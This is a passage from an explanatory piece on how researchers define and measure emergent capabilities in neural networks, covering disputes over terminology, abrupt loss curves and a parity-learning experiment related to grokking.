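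This standard is stricter than a security planner needs, because an attack can do the same damage whether the model relies on simple concepts or on thousands of shortcuts. But the internal difference may affect how well the model copes with an unfamiliar network, so it matters for predicting what else the model can do after it succeeds on one test.

Some of the dispute is only about words, because people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what to call the result. In month 8 of the example above, the model finishes the task 8% of the time. Someone who judges ability by reliable success would say the model doesn't have the capability yet, while someone who judges by the error rate would say the capability has been growing since month 0. Krakauer and colleagues would want to look inside the network before calling anything emergent.

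Researchers could also agree on the curve and still disagree about whether to call the rise sudden. Wei grants that scores might rise smoothly if developers trained a model at every possible size. He would still consider the rise notable if it followed a long flat stretch that gave no sign of it.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether the underlying quantity improves smoothly. Wei shows that on transcription into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

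Researchers can also test whether the inside of a network changes as abruptly as its behavior. Barak describes an experiment on parity, in which a network has to learn to tell whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. The network's weights on those positions changed more gradually before its error and loss dropped abruptly, a pattern also seen in grokking.
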